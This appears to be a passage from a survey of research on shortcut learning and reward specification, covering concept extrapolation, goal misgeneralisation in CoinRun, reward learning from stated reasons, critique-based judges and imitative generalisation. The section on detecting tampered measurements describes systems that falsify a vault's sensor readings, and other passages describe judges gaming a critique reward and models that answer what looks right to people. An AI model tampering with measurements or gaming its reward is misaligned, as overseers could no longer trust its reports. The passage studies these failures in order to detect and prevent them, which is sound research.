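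Their own method, *ACE* (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), requires disagreement on only some of the cases. The developer sets a minimum mix rate. With 1,000 unlabelled X-rays and a minimum of 10%, ACE finds the 50 for which "normal" from the first head and "collapsed" from the second is most probable. It also finds the 50 for which the reverse is most probable. It then adds this penalty to the usual one for the labelled cases:

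average over the first 50 of [ℓ(normal; f₁) + ℓ(collapsed; f₂)] + average over the second 50 of [ℓ(collapsed; f₁) + ℓ(normal; f₂)]

Here ℓ is the usual training penalty, with the stated answer in place of a human label. Each training step makes the heads more confident in their existing disagreements, and then ACE selects the cases again. The other 900 X-rays add nothing to the penalty. The correct pair of rules has no penalty as long as each type of exception is at least as common as the developer assumed.

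Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets in which the shortcut fitted every label. ACE with a minimum of 10% did best when the true mix rate was 10%. ACE with a minimum of 50% did best at 50% and above, but did poorly when exceptions were rarer. On the original Waterbirds, with its 240 exceptions restored, the 50% version averaged 92.8% for birds and 90.7% for backgrounds, compared with 91.0% and 72.9% for DivDis. The team used the true test labels to match each head to a feature, so these scores assume a correct choice between heads.

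A developer who doesn't know the mix rate can try several minimums and keep the highest one that doesn't sharply raise the penalty on held-out cases. This worked fairly well, but the team decided what counted as a sharp rise after seeing the true mix rates and test results.

### One human answer in CoinRun

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied an earlier version of ACE to an agent that plays a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same rewards. The team then placed the coin at random.

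The standard agent, trained for 200 million time steps, tended to run past the coin and jump against the right-hand wall. The ACE agent first explored 50 of the new levels without reward and saved the images. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for each goal. The agent could show a person two pictures, one scoring highly under each candidate, and the person would choose the picture that showed success. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the candidate that matched the chosen picture as its reward.

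| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right and jumps at random | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent pursuing both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one human answer | 71.70% |

The first row is important because an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it more than half the time. The standard agent was only 3.63 percentage points better than that, while the ACE agent with the human answer was 16.20 points better. Some of the improvement could have come from the extra practice in the new levels, which the standard agent didn't get. The ACE agent also still missed the coin in 28% of levels, so the paper's subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, claims too much. (Whether an agent should pursue both goals while it waits for an answer is a question for the later discussion of unfamiliar cases.)

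Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, give a similar demonstration with photographs. They recreated an old story about a tank detector that had learned to detect the weather, using pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark ones. Their algorithm found a second rule that fit the labels, then picked out the two unlabelled photographs on which the two rules differed most. From these, a person could tell at a glance which rule detected tanks. The results are pictures, with no accuracy figures, so they illustrate the human's part in the method better than they show how reliable it is.

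### Detecting tampered measurements

One task in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) is a small experimental version of the Alignment Research Center's vault example, in which a thief hacks the camera. In the task, a short program may or may not remove a diamond from a simulated vault, and several print statements then report whether the diamond is there. The program can tamper with these measurements, for example by making the function that converts the vault's contents to text always output "Diamond". A language model trained on the measurements has to classify whether the diamond is really present.

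Daniels and colleagues used trusted programs, whose measurements were always accurate, as the labelled cases and untrusted programs, some of which tampered with the measurements, as the unlabelled ones. Tampering always makes a missing diamond look present, so they had ACE search for disagreement in that direction only. They ran the same kind of test on generated stories. The models were small, with 350 million parameters for the vault test and 1 billion for the stories.

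A classifier trained to recognise failed tampering, where some measurements contradict others, did best on both tasks. Its AUC, the measure used earlier for the X-ray classifiers, was 0.985 on the vault task and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the vault task. On the stories, ACE clearly beat DivDis and the simpler baselines but not the tampering classifier.

This result is encouraging because ACE used no measurements from the untrusted programs, so it might still work when an AI system tampers too skilfully to leave contradictions. But the benchmark's creators had reported only 0.95 and 0.86 for the same leading method. Daniels and colleagues suspect that random differences in training caused the discrepancy. If so, small gaps between methods on this benchmark are weak evidence that one method is better.

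### When the right rule is missing from the list

All these methods need unlabelled cases in which some of the features appear without the others. More X-rays from the invented hospital's wards wouldn't help, so the developer would have to get X-rays elsewhere, perhaps from an emergency department that takes them before treatment.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied the mix of unlabelled data given to DivDis and D-BAT. Each method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mix differed from the one that suited it best, and no method of this kind can beat chance once the data contains no exceptions to the shortcut. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a related limit for methods that compare labelled data from several sources. If the shortcut works the same way in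 every source, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the right features. Data from a few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than data from many similar ones.

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, encourage models to disagree on difficult training cases, which removes the need for a separate unlabelled collection. This could help when the training data contain a few exceptions. It seems less promising when they contain none, since a difficult case would then be only a blurry X-ray or an unusual patient.

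Even with suitable data, a huge number of rules are possible, because a flexible network can fit the labels and still give any pattern of answers elsewhere. For 100 unlabelled X-rays with two possible answers each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or more than 10³⁰. Benoit and colleagues prove that a list of rules can be very diverse and still contain no useful rule. Suppose two unlabelled X-rays both show a collapsed lung. One rule labels only the first "collapsed", another labels only the second, and a third labels neither. Any two of these rules differ on at least one X-ray, but none gets more than one right. The theorem shows that for any number of cases n, there are 2n − 1 such rules that all do no better than guessing.

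In practice, the network's design and earlier training determine which few rules appear. Benoit and colleagues found gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between the best and second-best choice of network, and the best choice changed with the dataset. In one experiment, they changed only the unlabelled images. A simple network scored 89.2% with one unlabelled set and 55.4% with another, while a more elaborate network scored 56.7% with the first and 77.0% with the second. A developer would struggle to know beforehand which combination to use.

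Going from two heads to five made no meaningful difference on the realistic image datasets, although four heads had beaten two on Lee and colleagues' four-picture test. These results are compatible because the four-picture test was built to contain four separate features. Extra heads help when the network would otherwise miss a feature it can learn, but not when it has trouble representing the feature.

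The methods can also find differences that nobody cares about. Daniels and colleagues warn that heads may fit all the labels but disagree because of unrelated features. At the hospital, one head might use the drain and the other the brightness of the image. A radiologist who labelled an image would then be choosing between two bad rules. It is worth paying for more than one label, because a single label shows only which rule does better on that case, while a dozen or more can show that both are poor.

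Systematic mistakes in the labels cause a different problem. DivDis and ACE require every head to fit the labels, and the human simulator would still fit mistaken labels better than the direct translator would. The tampering experiment avoided this problem by using accurate labels for the trusted programs.

### Rival rules in language models

A developer may not want to choose only one rule for a reward model, since people have different preferences. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) keeps many reward models as heads on one network and uses a few labels from the new setting to weight each one, without further training. This method can combine partly correct heads, but it still depends on what the heads have learned.

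More recent work looks for the shortcut itself. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers language models whose fine-tuning examples teach a task along with something unintended. For instance, examples of flawed code might teach a model to write such code, or they might teach it a harmful persona that also appears in other conversations. The method assumes that the unintended part is more surprising to the original model than the task, and therefore produces larger adjustments during training. This is plausible for a harmful persona that safety training has just suppressed, but less so for a shortcut already common in ordinary text, such as the gender stereotypes that D'Amour and colleagues found in BERT.

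*UNMASK* (2026) first finds which attributes correlate with a label in a text classifier's training data, then tests which of those the classifier uses. In the first step, it flags an attribute a when P(label | a) differs from P(label). The second step is valuable because a model may ignore many of the correlations in its data. However, the formula doesn't distinguish shortcuts from reasons, so a person still has to say which attributes should count. At the invented hospital, 40% of the X-rays are labelled "collapsed", but this rises to 100% both among those with a drain and among those where the lung has come away from the chest wall.

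This choice is easier if the candidate features have names. *S²COPE* (2026) uses a model that handles both images and text to describe in words what distinguishes pictures. It tested the method on 29,967 images of skin lesions, some of which showed coloured calibration patches associated with harmless lesions. The descriptions included "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although nobody had told the model about the patches. A doctor can reject these as reasons for a diagnosis without labelling any more lesions.

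Most of the shortcut's influence remained after the team named it and tried to remove it. They used patch labels to choose which descriptions to filter on, filtered out images with patches, and retrained the classifier. They then added a patch to pictures of malignant lesions that the classifier had previously got right. This caused errors in 59.9% of cases, down from 74.9% before the filtering.

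## Collecting reasons with the labels and training on both

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information, and none about which of two rules is right if both predict the same answer. But a radiologist who marks an X-ray "collapsed" usually knows why, and can add "because the lung has come away from the chest wall" in a few seconds. That reason favours the lung rule over the drain rule without anyone having to find an X-ray on which the two rules disagree.

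A *rationale* is a reason put into words. Researchers have tried several ways of converting rationales into extra labels, penalties or rewards.

### Turning explanations into labelling programs

Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, turned explanations into small programs that could label further cases. In one task, people read a news sentence that named two people and judged whether it suggested the two were married. One explanation for a "yes" was that "her husband" appeared within three words of the second name.

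A hand-written grammar converted each explanation into several candidate programs. The system discarded programs that mislabelled the example they came from or gave every case the same label. The remaining programs labelled thousands of new sentences. Where they disagreed, the system gave less weight to programs that often conflicted with the others. It then trained a classifier on the combined labels.

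The marriage classifier reached an F1 score of 50.1 with 30 explanations, compared with 15.5 with 30 plain labels and 41.8 with 3,000. The advantage was much smaller on a task about proteins, where 30 explanations did about as well as 150 labels. *Teach me how to Label* (2021) cites another experiment in which one explanation improved a model as much as 13 to 30 labels did. A large enough set of plain labels did better than the explanations, and the marriage classifier scored 55.0 with 10,000 of them.

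The stated reasons were often only roughly right. When Hancock and colleagues changed one element of a program at a time, they found a more accurate version 57% of the time. One person had explained a "yes" by saying that "husband" came right before the first name. Applied generally, this rule was 13.6% accurate, while the same rule for the second name was 66.2% accurate.

The final classifier also learned only from the generated labels, so it could use any feature that correlated with them. This helped on sentences from the same source, where the classifier scored 4.3 points higher than the programs alone. On unfamiliar cases, using such features could reintroduce the shortcuts.

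### Splitting a reward along the stated reason

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) build the reason into the reward model. Their method, ReCouPLe, learns from comparisons between *trajectories*, short records of what a robot observed and did. In their main example, a robot arm should pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube is always red in training, so "prefer the larger cube" and "prefer the red cube" both fit every comparison.

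A language model, which training leaves unchanged, converts the task description into a list of numbers θ and the reason into another list ψ. An encoder converts a trajectory τ into a list φ(τ) of the same length, and training adjusts only this encoder. The reward is r(τ) = φ(τ) · θ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. ReCouPLe then splits φ(τ) into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

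φ∥(τ) = (φ(τ) · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ⊥(τ) = φ(τ) − φ∥(τ)

Here ‖ψ‖² is ψ · ψ. The reward splits the same way, into r∥ = φ∥ · θ and r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ.

Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the encoder records size in the first and colour in the second. The reason "the cube is larger" is ψ = (2, 0), the picking task is θ = (1, 1), and a trajectory that picks the large red cube has φ = (1, 1). Then φ · ψ = 2 and ‖ψ‖² = 4, which gives φ∥ = (1, 0) and φ⊥ = (0, 1). Each part contributes 1 to the total reward of 2.

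A trajectory that picks the small blue cube has φ = (−1, −1) and a reward of −2. The reward for picking the large red cube is 4 points higher, 2 from size and 2 from colour. If the colours are swapped, the large blue cube has φ = (1, −1) and the small red one has φ = (−1, 1). Both rewards are then 0, so the model can't rank one trajectory above the other.

ReCouPLe trains the encoder with three penalties. The first is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty, calculated from the part along the reason only. For a preferred trajectory A and a rejected one B:

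L_reason = −ln σ(r∥(A) − r∥(B))

In the example, the lead along the reason is 2, so this penalty is about 0.13. If an encoder recorded only colour, in the second number, its lead along the reason would be 0 and its penalty would be 0.69, the same as for guessing.

The second penalty stops everything else from influencing the preference:

L_eq = (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))²

Here it is 2² = 4, and it falls to zero when colour no longer affects the comparison. This strict version fits poorly when the trajectories also differ in other ways that matter, so Hwang and colleagues offer a looser one, −ln σ(d∥ − d⊥) plus the ordinary Bradley–Terry penalty on the whole reward, where d∥ and d⊥ are A's leads on the two parts. It favours rewards in which the stated reason accounts for more of A's lead than everything else does.

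The third penalty keeps the reward from consisting almost entirely of the part along the reason. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is:

L_ratio = max(0, |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥|) − α)

The developer chooses the limit α. The encoder can meet this limit by adding the same amount at right angles to both trajectories, which leaves the comparison unchanged. The total penalty is L_reason plus a weighted sum of the other two penalties.

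None of these formulas ties the direction ψ to size. In the picking task alone, an encoder that recorded red as (1, 0) and blue as (−1, 0) would get the same penalties as one that recorded large as (1, 0) and small as (−1, 0). A second task with the same reason but the opposite colours can distinguish the two encoders. Hwang and colleagues included one in which the robot places the larger cube, which is always blue, in a bin. Suppose this task's description is θ = (1, −1). The table gives the larger cube's lead in each task.

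| What the encoder records | Picking: along the reason | Picking: at right angles | Placing: along the reason | Placing: at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, in the first number | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Colour, in the second number | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Colour, in the first number | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Ordinary training on both tasks doesn't distinguish between the first two rows, because the second number can count in favour of red in one task and blue in the other. ReCouPLe penalises the second row because its lead comes from the wrong part, and the third because it gives the wrong cube a higher score when placing. A complicated encoder could still record "red when picking, blue when placing" in the first number, so the method makes the shortcut harder to learn but doesn't rule it out.

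This also means the content of the reason may matter less than it seems to. Every comparison in the main cube experiments had the same reason, so in principle another fixed sentence might have provided a shared direction nearly as well. Experiments where the reasons vary from pair to pair are a better test of whether the method uses their meaning.

### What ReCouPLe achieved

Hwang and colleagues measured how often the reward model scored the preferred trajectory higher. Random guessing would get 0.50. The ReCouPLe figures are for the strict version.

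| Test | Labels only, one task | Labels only, several tasks | Reason as an extra prediction | ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, colours swapped | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Picking from camera images, colours swapped | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Pulling, colours swapped | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| A task absent from training | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

ReCouPLe trained on several tasks, so the fairest comparison is with training on labels from several tasks. By that comparison, reasons raised accuracy in the first test by 22 percentage points, not 28. The score of 0.17 with images is far below guessing because the models had learned to rely on colour, which now indicated the wrong cube. On the pulling task, ReCouPLe did slightly worse than the two other methods that trained on several tasks.

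The "extra prediction" method trained the model to predict the preference from φ · ψ as well as from the reward. The reward could still use colour, which probably explains why the method helped so little in most tests. It did better with images and four training tasks, raising picking accuracy from 0.53 to 0.81, but ReCouPLe reached 0.96. When the team removed the penalty on the part at right angles, ReCouPLe's average accuracy with swapped colours fell from 0.87 to 0.73. Much of its advantage therefore comes from limiting what else can explain a preference.

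Adding comparisons did not make up for the lack of reasons. As the number of comparisons per task increased from 200 to 2,000, accuracy on picking with swapped colours rose from 0.57 to 0.69 without reasons and from 0.73 to 0.91 with ReCouPLe.

The last row of the table comes from a different simulation, in which the reasons did vary. The robot trained on pushing a puck, pushing it round a wall, and lifting it over a wall, and was tested on lifting the puck and placing it with no wall in the way. Accuracy on the test task rose from 0.55 to 0.66, which is promising, but each task had only 100 test pairs. On the training task of pushing round a wall, accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.84.

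Programs, not people, generated all of these reasons. In the cube tasks, a program attached "the cube is larger" to each pair. In the puck tasks, a program had access to the true reward and to how much each component, such as a firm grip or progress towards the goal, favoured the preferred trajectory. It sampled one component as the reason, with probability proportional to e raised to the size of that component's advantage. If grip favoured the trajectory by 2 points and progress by 1, and no other component was involved, the program would cite grip 73% of the time. It could therefore cite a minor reason, but its errors were random, whereas a person might make the same mistake every time.

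ReCouPLe worked well with varied wording. Accuracy on picking rose from 0.82 to 0.87 with 16 paraphrases for each task, including "smaller cube is not picked". But all the paraphrases were true, so this did not test the effect of false reasons.

### Rewarding a judge for matching human critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses reasons written by people to study *generative reward models*, which are language models that write a critique of two answers and then name the better one. Developers usually train these models by rewarding correct choices, but a guess between two answers is right half the time.

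In one example from Wang and colleagues, a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It picks the right one because it is better structured, and calls both factually correct, but according to the human critique the other answer contains historical errors. A judge that learned to reward structure would do badly on a well-organised answer full of mistakes. By their measure, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique, compared with 44% for one small specialised judge.

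Their training gives a bonus when the judge's critique matches the human one:

- −1 if the output is in the wrong format
- 0 if the judge picks the wrong answer
- 1 if it picks the right answer with a poor critique
- 1 + λ if it picks the right answer with a matching critique

The developer sets λ between 0 and 1. Another language model checks whether the critiques match by extracting the main points of each and computing an F1 score, and the judge gets the bonus if the score is above 0.5. Suppose the human made two points and the judge made four, including both of the human's. Half of the judge's points match and it missed none of the human's, so F1 is 0.67 and it gets the bonus. If the judge had made eight points, including the same two, F1 would be 0.40 and it would not get the bonus.

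This discourages a judge from listing every possible complaint, which it did when the team rewarded it only for covering the human's points. In longer runs, the judge also learned to repeat the same critique, so the team had the scoring model check for repetition.

Human critiques made the scoring more reliable. On 49 critiques that the team had checked by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% correctly on its own and 92% when it compared the main points with those of a human critique.

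Most comparison datasets contain no critiques, so Wang and colleagues train a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward that a human critique would have produced. It takes the prompt, both answers and the judge's critique as input. For a correct choice without a human critique, the judge receives a reward of 1 + max(0, M − 1), where M is MetaRM's prediction. A prediction of 1.3 adds 0.3 to the reward. The judge's critiques change during training, so at each step the team first updates MetaRM on examples with human critiques and then uses it on the rest.

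In a test where only half the examples had human critiques, this worked about as well as having critiques for all of them. Giving the bonus only to the half with critiques, and ordinary rewards to the rest, did worse than ignoring the critiques. The team attributes the worse result to the conflict between the two kinds of reward.

For a judge with 7 billion parameters, the critique reward raised accuracy modestly, from 71.3% to 73.8% on HelpSteer3, the dataset that supplied the critiques. The average over seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8% for the latter, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The gain on a creative-writing benchmark was only 0.4 percentage points.

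The team also used the judge to train a chatbot. Four other language models compared this chatbot's answers with those of a chatbot trained with a judge that had learned from choices alone. The first chatbot won 52% of the comparisons and lost 39%. Its answers were also shorter, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result. People might have chosen differently from the language models, though.

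### When explanations help on unfamiliar datasets

A simpler approach, *self-rationalisation*, trains a model to produce an explanation together with its label. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (Yang, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 19 datasets that the models had not trained on. The tasks were to decide whether one text follows from another, to check claims against evidence, and to find errors in summaries. Every model learned from explanations, so the study can't show whether adding them works better than training on labels alone.

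Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) did make that comparison in an earlier study, *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They trained six small language models with and without human-written rationales. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The training data contained many shortcuts, such as the words "sleeping" and "nobody", which often appeared in contradictions.

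Rationales made four of the six models less dependent on shortcuts when training data were scarce. With more data, up to 100,000 examples, they made most of the models worse on at least some shortcut tests. The two T5 models did worse with rationales at every data size on a test for reliance on superficial sentence structure. Larger models generally benefited more than smaller ones in the same family. The largest had 774 million parameters, so the results may not hold for current models.

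These models wrote the label first and the explanation second. A model trained this way can use a shortcut to choose the label and then write the kind of explanation that usually goes with it. By contrast, ReCouPLe's penalties act directly on the score that determines the preference, and Wang and colleagues' judge writes its critique before choosing. Reversing the order may not be enough, though. Ross and colleagues put the label first because earlier research had found that this gave more accurate labels.

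Yang and colleagues' results are more useful for choosing which explanations to collect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo, on 128 examples of each label from one of two sources. Its average F1 on the 19 datasets was 63.2 after training on fact-checking examples with explanations and 55.7 after training on sentence pairs with explanations. The source mattered more than the method of selecting examples from it. GPT-3 wrote the fact-checking explanations, and they scored well below the human-written ones for the sentence pairs on an automatic measure. Training on higher-scoring explanations therefore didn't guarantee better labels from the model, although the two sources also differ in subject and length.

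Training on more examples could also make the explanations worse. People rated OLMo's explanations at 0.64 out of 1 after it trained on 128 sentence pairs per label, but at 0.41 after it trained on the full collection. One explanation from the model trained on the full collection read "Guns is hard to form a hard hard hard hard."

### What reasons cost

In Hancock and colleagues' experiments, collecting 30 labels with explanations took as long as collecting 60 plain labels, so each explanation added about as much time as one more label. They cite an earlier study in which highlighting the relevant words also doubled the labelling time.

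ReCouPLe may not need a reason for every comparison. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, it scored 0.78 on picking with swapped colours. At Hancock and colleagues' rate, reasons for 250 of 1,000 comparisons would add 25% to the labelling time. Collecting 2,000 comparisons without reasons would double the labelling time, and training on them scored only 0.69. These time estimates are rough because a program generated ReCouPLe's reasons, and people would take much longer to write careful critiques of long chatbot answers than to write "the cube is larger".

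Reasons are most useful when the developer suspects a shortcut but can't easily get cases without it. A developer who can get a few dozen X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains should probably pay to have those labelled before collecting reasons.

### When people misreport why they chose

People don't always know why they made a choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online participants to compare pairs of chatbot answers. After four of each person's 20 comparisons, Wu presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One had preferred an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

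Some of the other justifications described the answer the participant had originally chosen, so participants who missed a swap didn't always invent a reason. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many of the choices were close. Wu's experiment shows that people can sincerely justify a choice they didn't make, but it doesn't measure how often the reasons they normally give are wrong.

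Wu describes a classic experiment that is closer to that question. Shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choices by citing differences between the stockings.

A false reason can do more damage than a missing one. Suppose raters prefer some answers for their length but say they prefer them for their accuracy. ReCouPLe's first penalty would reward an encoder for recording length along the direction for "more accurate", just as the encoder in the last row of the earlier table records colour along the direction for "larger". The reward model would have learned to favour longer answers, but the stated reasons would make it appear to favour accurate ones.

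In other cases, the stated reason may be better evidence than the choice. A rater who wants accurate answers but was swayed by length may cite accuracy because they would have chosen on that basis if they had paid more attention. The reason would then support the informed label, and the choice would be a mistake. The developer can't tell from the stated reason alone which of these has happened.

Some raters may have no settled preference to explain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of the kind developers use to train chatbots on human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Such raters may think of a reason only because they were asked for one.

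Nobody yet knows how much false reasons harm these training methods in practice. Wu tested false labels instead, by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 30% of a reward model's training comparisons. Swaps in the closest comparisons nearly destroyed the model's ability to separate good answers from bad, while swaps in the clearest comparisons did much less damage. Random swaps also strengthened the correlation between a response's length and its score, from 0.16 to 0.29. If people's reasons are also least reliable for close choices, a developer could collect reasons mainly for clear ones.

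Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose, which at least prevents them from inventing a reason to fit the choice. A developer can also test a stated reason on a new case. If someone says they chose the red cube for its size, the developer can ask them to choose between a large blue cube and a small red one. If they pick the small red one, size was not the reason.

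## Recovering reasons that nobody wrote down

Most existing labels came without reasons, and the people who gave them are often no longer available to ask. A developer can still search for an explanation that fits the labels. Since many explanations will fit, the result depends on the prior, which is how plausible each explanation was before anyone saw the labels. At the invented hospital, any doctor would have found the lung rule more plausible than the drain rule from the start.

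In 2020 Paul Christiano proposed using this kind of human judgement in training, an idea he called *learning the prior*. In 2021 Beth Barnes explained a simplified version called *imitative generalisation*.

### Searching for a plausible explanation

A neural network's design and training method give it its own prior, which nobody writes down. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical account of the proposal, explains why Christiano considered this prior a safety problem. It may favour answers that will look right to people, as the human simulator's do, over answers that are true.

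Christiano's alternative takes the prior from people. Call a case x, its label y, and a text that explains how to label cases z. The text might contain descriptions, rules of thumb and background facts. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. People judge how plausible z is on its face, which gives Prior(z).
2. People assume that z is true, look at one labelled case at a time, and say how probable its label is. This gives P(y | x, z).
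3. A search looks for the text with the highest score, called z*.
4. People who have z* in front of them label a random sample of the new cases.
5. A model trains on those labels and then labels the rest of the new cases.

The score in step 3 is:

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where the sum covers every labelled case

It comes from Bayes' rule, under which the probability of z given the labels is proportional to Prior(z) multiplied by P(y | x, z) for every case. This assumes that once someone knows z, knowing the label of one case doesn't help them predict the label of another. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. So z* is the explanation that people would think most probable if they could take in the whole dataset, but nobody has to read more than z and one case at a time. Even that is too much work for millions of cases and candidate texts, so models learn to imitate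 people's answers in the first two steps. The models need fresh human answers as the search moves on to new texts.

### Huskies on snow

Barnes's example is a collection of dog photographs labelled by breed. The people available know what dogs are but can't name the breeds. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass.

Suppose there are 1,000 labelled photographs and no breed except the husky appears on snow. One candidate text describes a husky as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog. Another says that a photograph shows a husky if the lower half of the image is mostly white. If a reader of either text gives the correct label a 95% probability on every photograph, both texts score 1,000 × ln 0.95 = −51.3 for fit. People find the first text fairly plausible, at 1 in 100, and the second absurd, at 1 in a million.

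| Text | log Prior(z) | Fit to the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluffy, wolf-like dog | −4.6 | −51.3 | −55.9 |
| White lower half | −13.8 | −51.3 | −65.1 |

The gap of 9.2 makes the first text 10,000 times as probable as the second. This equals the ratio between their priors, because the labels fit both texts equally well.

However, the prior counts only once, while every photograph adds to the fit. If the wolf-like description were slightly harder to apply, so that its readers gave the correct label 94% of the time instead of 95%, its fit would fall to −61.9 and its total to −66.5, and the white-lower-half text would win. A human prior can therefore decide between descriptions that fit about equally well, but a shortcut that predicts the training labels clearly better, like the surgical ink in the skin-cancer pictures, can outweigh it. A more complete text might avoid this, if the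 search could find it. For example, if z said that huskies are wolf-like dogs and that this particular collection shows them all on snow, its readers could use the snow for the old photographs and ignore it for the new ones.

The final model faces no change of distribution, because it trains on a random sample of the new photographs, including huskies on grass, and labels other photographs from the same source. People who have read z* generalise from snow to grass when they label that sample. The model still reproduces what people would say, but these people can use all the information in z* from the labelled data, so the target is closer to the informed label.

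For real dog breeds, the developer could buy a guidebook. The scheme is meant for subjects that have no guidebook, where the pattern is too complicated for anyone to work out by looking through the data. It also differs from asking a model for a prediction and an explanation, then penalising explanations that sound suspicious. Such an explanation need not reflect how the model reached its answer, whereas z scores well only if people can use it to predict the labels.

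### Objections to the scheme

A few pages of text can't hold everything a large network learns from billions of examples. Christiano originally imagined that z could be as large as a library. AI systems would find the relevant passages and argue about what they implied, and a person would read only small parts. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, about a year later he instead thought z would have to resemble the structure of the network itself. The researcher Geoffrey Irving likewise thought z would probably be the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

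People can't read weights, so Barnes suggested attaching notes to the network describing what its parts detect. But someone could attach the note "husky detector" to a part that detects snow, and the network would fit the labels just as well. The people judging plausibility would have to notice that this part takes no information from the ears, the coat or the tail. If z has to be an annotated network, the scheme depends on much the same research as any other attempt to understand what networks have learned.

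Another objection is that people are bad at assigning priors, even to simple statements, and z would contain many interdependent claims. Defenders of the scheme reply that people could compare two versions of z rather than assign a number to each, and could use AI systems to help them think. They add that no better prior is available than that of people with the best available help. Even if that is true, the prior might not be good enough, because people who share a false belief about the subject will prefer a z that contains it.

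Searching over texts is also difficult. Training can improve a network's weights in tiny steps, but changing one word of an explanation can reverse its meaning. One option is to have people write candidate explanations and revisions, train a model to imitate them, and search among the model's suggestions. This wouldn't help with patterns that people recognise but can't describe. Teaching someone a breed from pictures is probably easier than writing down how to recognise it, so z might need diagrams as well as words.

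Finally, a random sample guarantees only that the final model is good on average. A model that fails on one case in 10,000 has a 90% chance of showing no failures in a sample of 1,000. The calculation is the same whether the failure is accidental or deliberate. Christiano accepted the point and regarded rare failures as a separate problem that other methods would have to solve.

In a 2021 interview quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Barnes said they had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, only what seemed the right direction.

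### Fitting a prior to human judgements

Researchers have since built several parts of the scheme, mostly for other purposes. The work closest to the original idea comes from cognitive science. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) models how people guess a rule from a few examples and estimates their prior from their guesses.

In one task, the "number game", people see a few numbers that belong to a hidden set and rate how likely other numbers are to belong. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they are nearly certain that the set is the powers of two. Ellis's model assumes that the examples come at random from the set, apart from a small allowance for error. For numbers from 1 to 100, leaving out that allowance, this gives:

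| Rule | Numbers that fit | Probability of these four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 |
| Powers of two | 7 | 1 in 2,401 |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 1 in 256 |

The examples are strong evidence against "even numbers", because such a neat set would be a remarkable coincidence under that rule. But they favour the last rule over the powers of two by about nine to one, yet people choose the powers of two. In this model, only the prior can explain this choice.

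The system starts by showing the examples to a language model, which proposes up to 100 rules in English. It translates each rule into a short computer program, so that it can check which numbers fit. Each rule C then gets a weight equal to its prior multiplied by the probability of the examples, and the rules vote on every other number in proportion to their weights. The prior has the form:

p(C) ∝ exp(θ · φ(C))

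Here φ(C) is a list of 384 numbers that a small language model computes from the wording of the rule. Ellis fitted the weights θ so that the votes matched the ratings people gave, without anyone having to state the rule they had in mind.

With 50 to 100 proposed rules, the fitted prior closely predicted the average ratings of eight people, including ratings not used in the fitting. When GPT-4 was asked directly whether each number belonged, its answers were clearly different from people's.

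Ellis also tested the model on a harder task, using data from 1,596 people who had tried to learn 112 hidden concepts about coloured shapes, such as the largest shape in a group. They saw the shapes in a series of small batches and got feedback after each. The model accounted for 81% of the variation in their answers and came within 3% of their accuracy. Fitting the prior to people was crucial, because an unfitted prior from a language model was too sensitive to how a rule was phrased.

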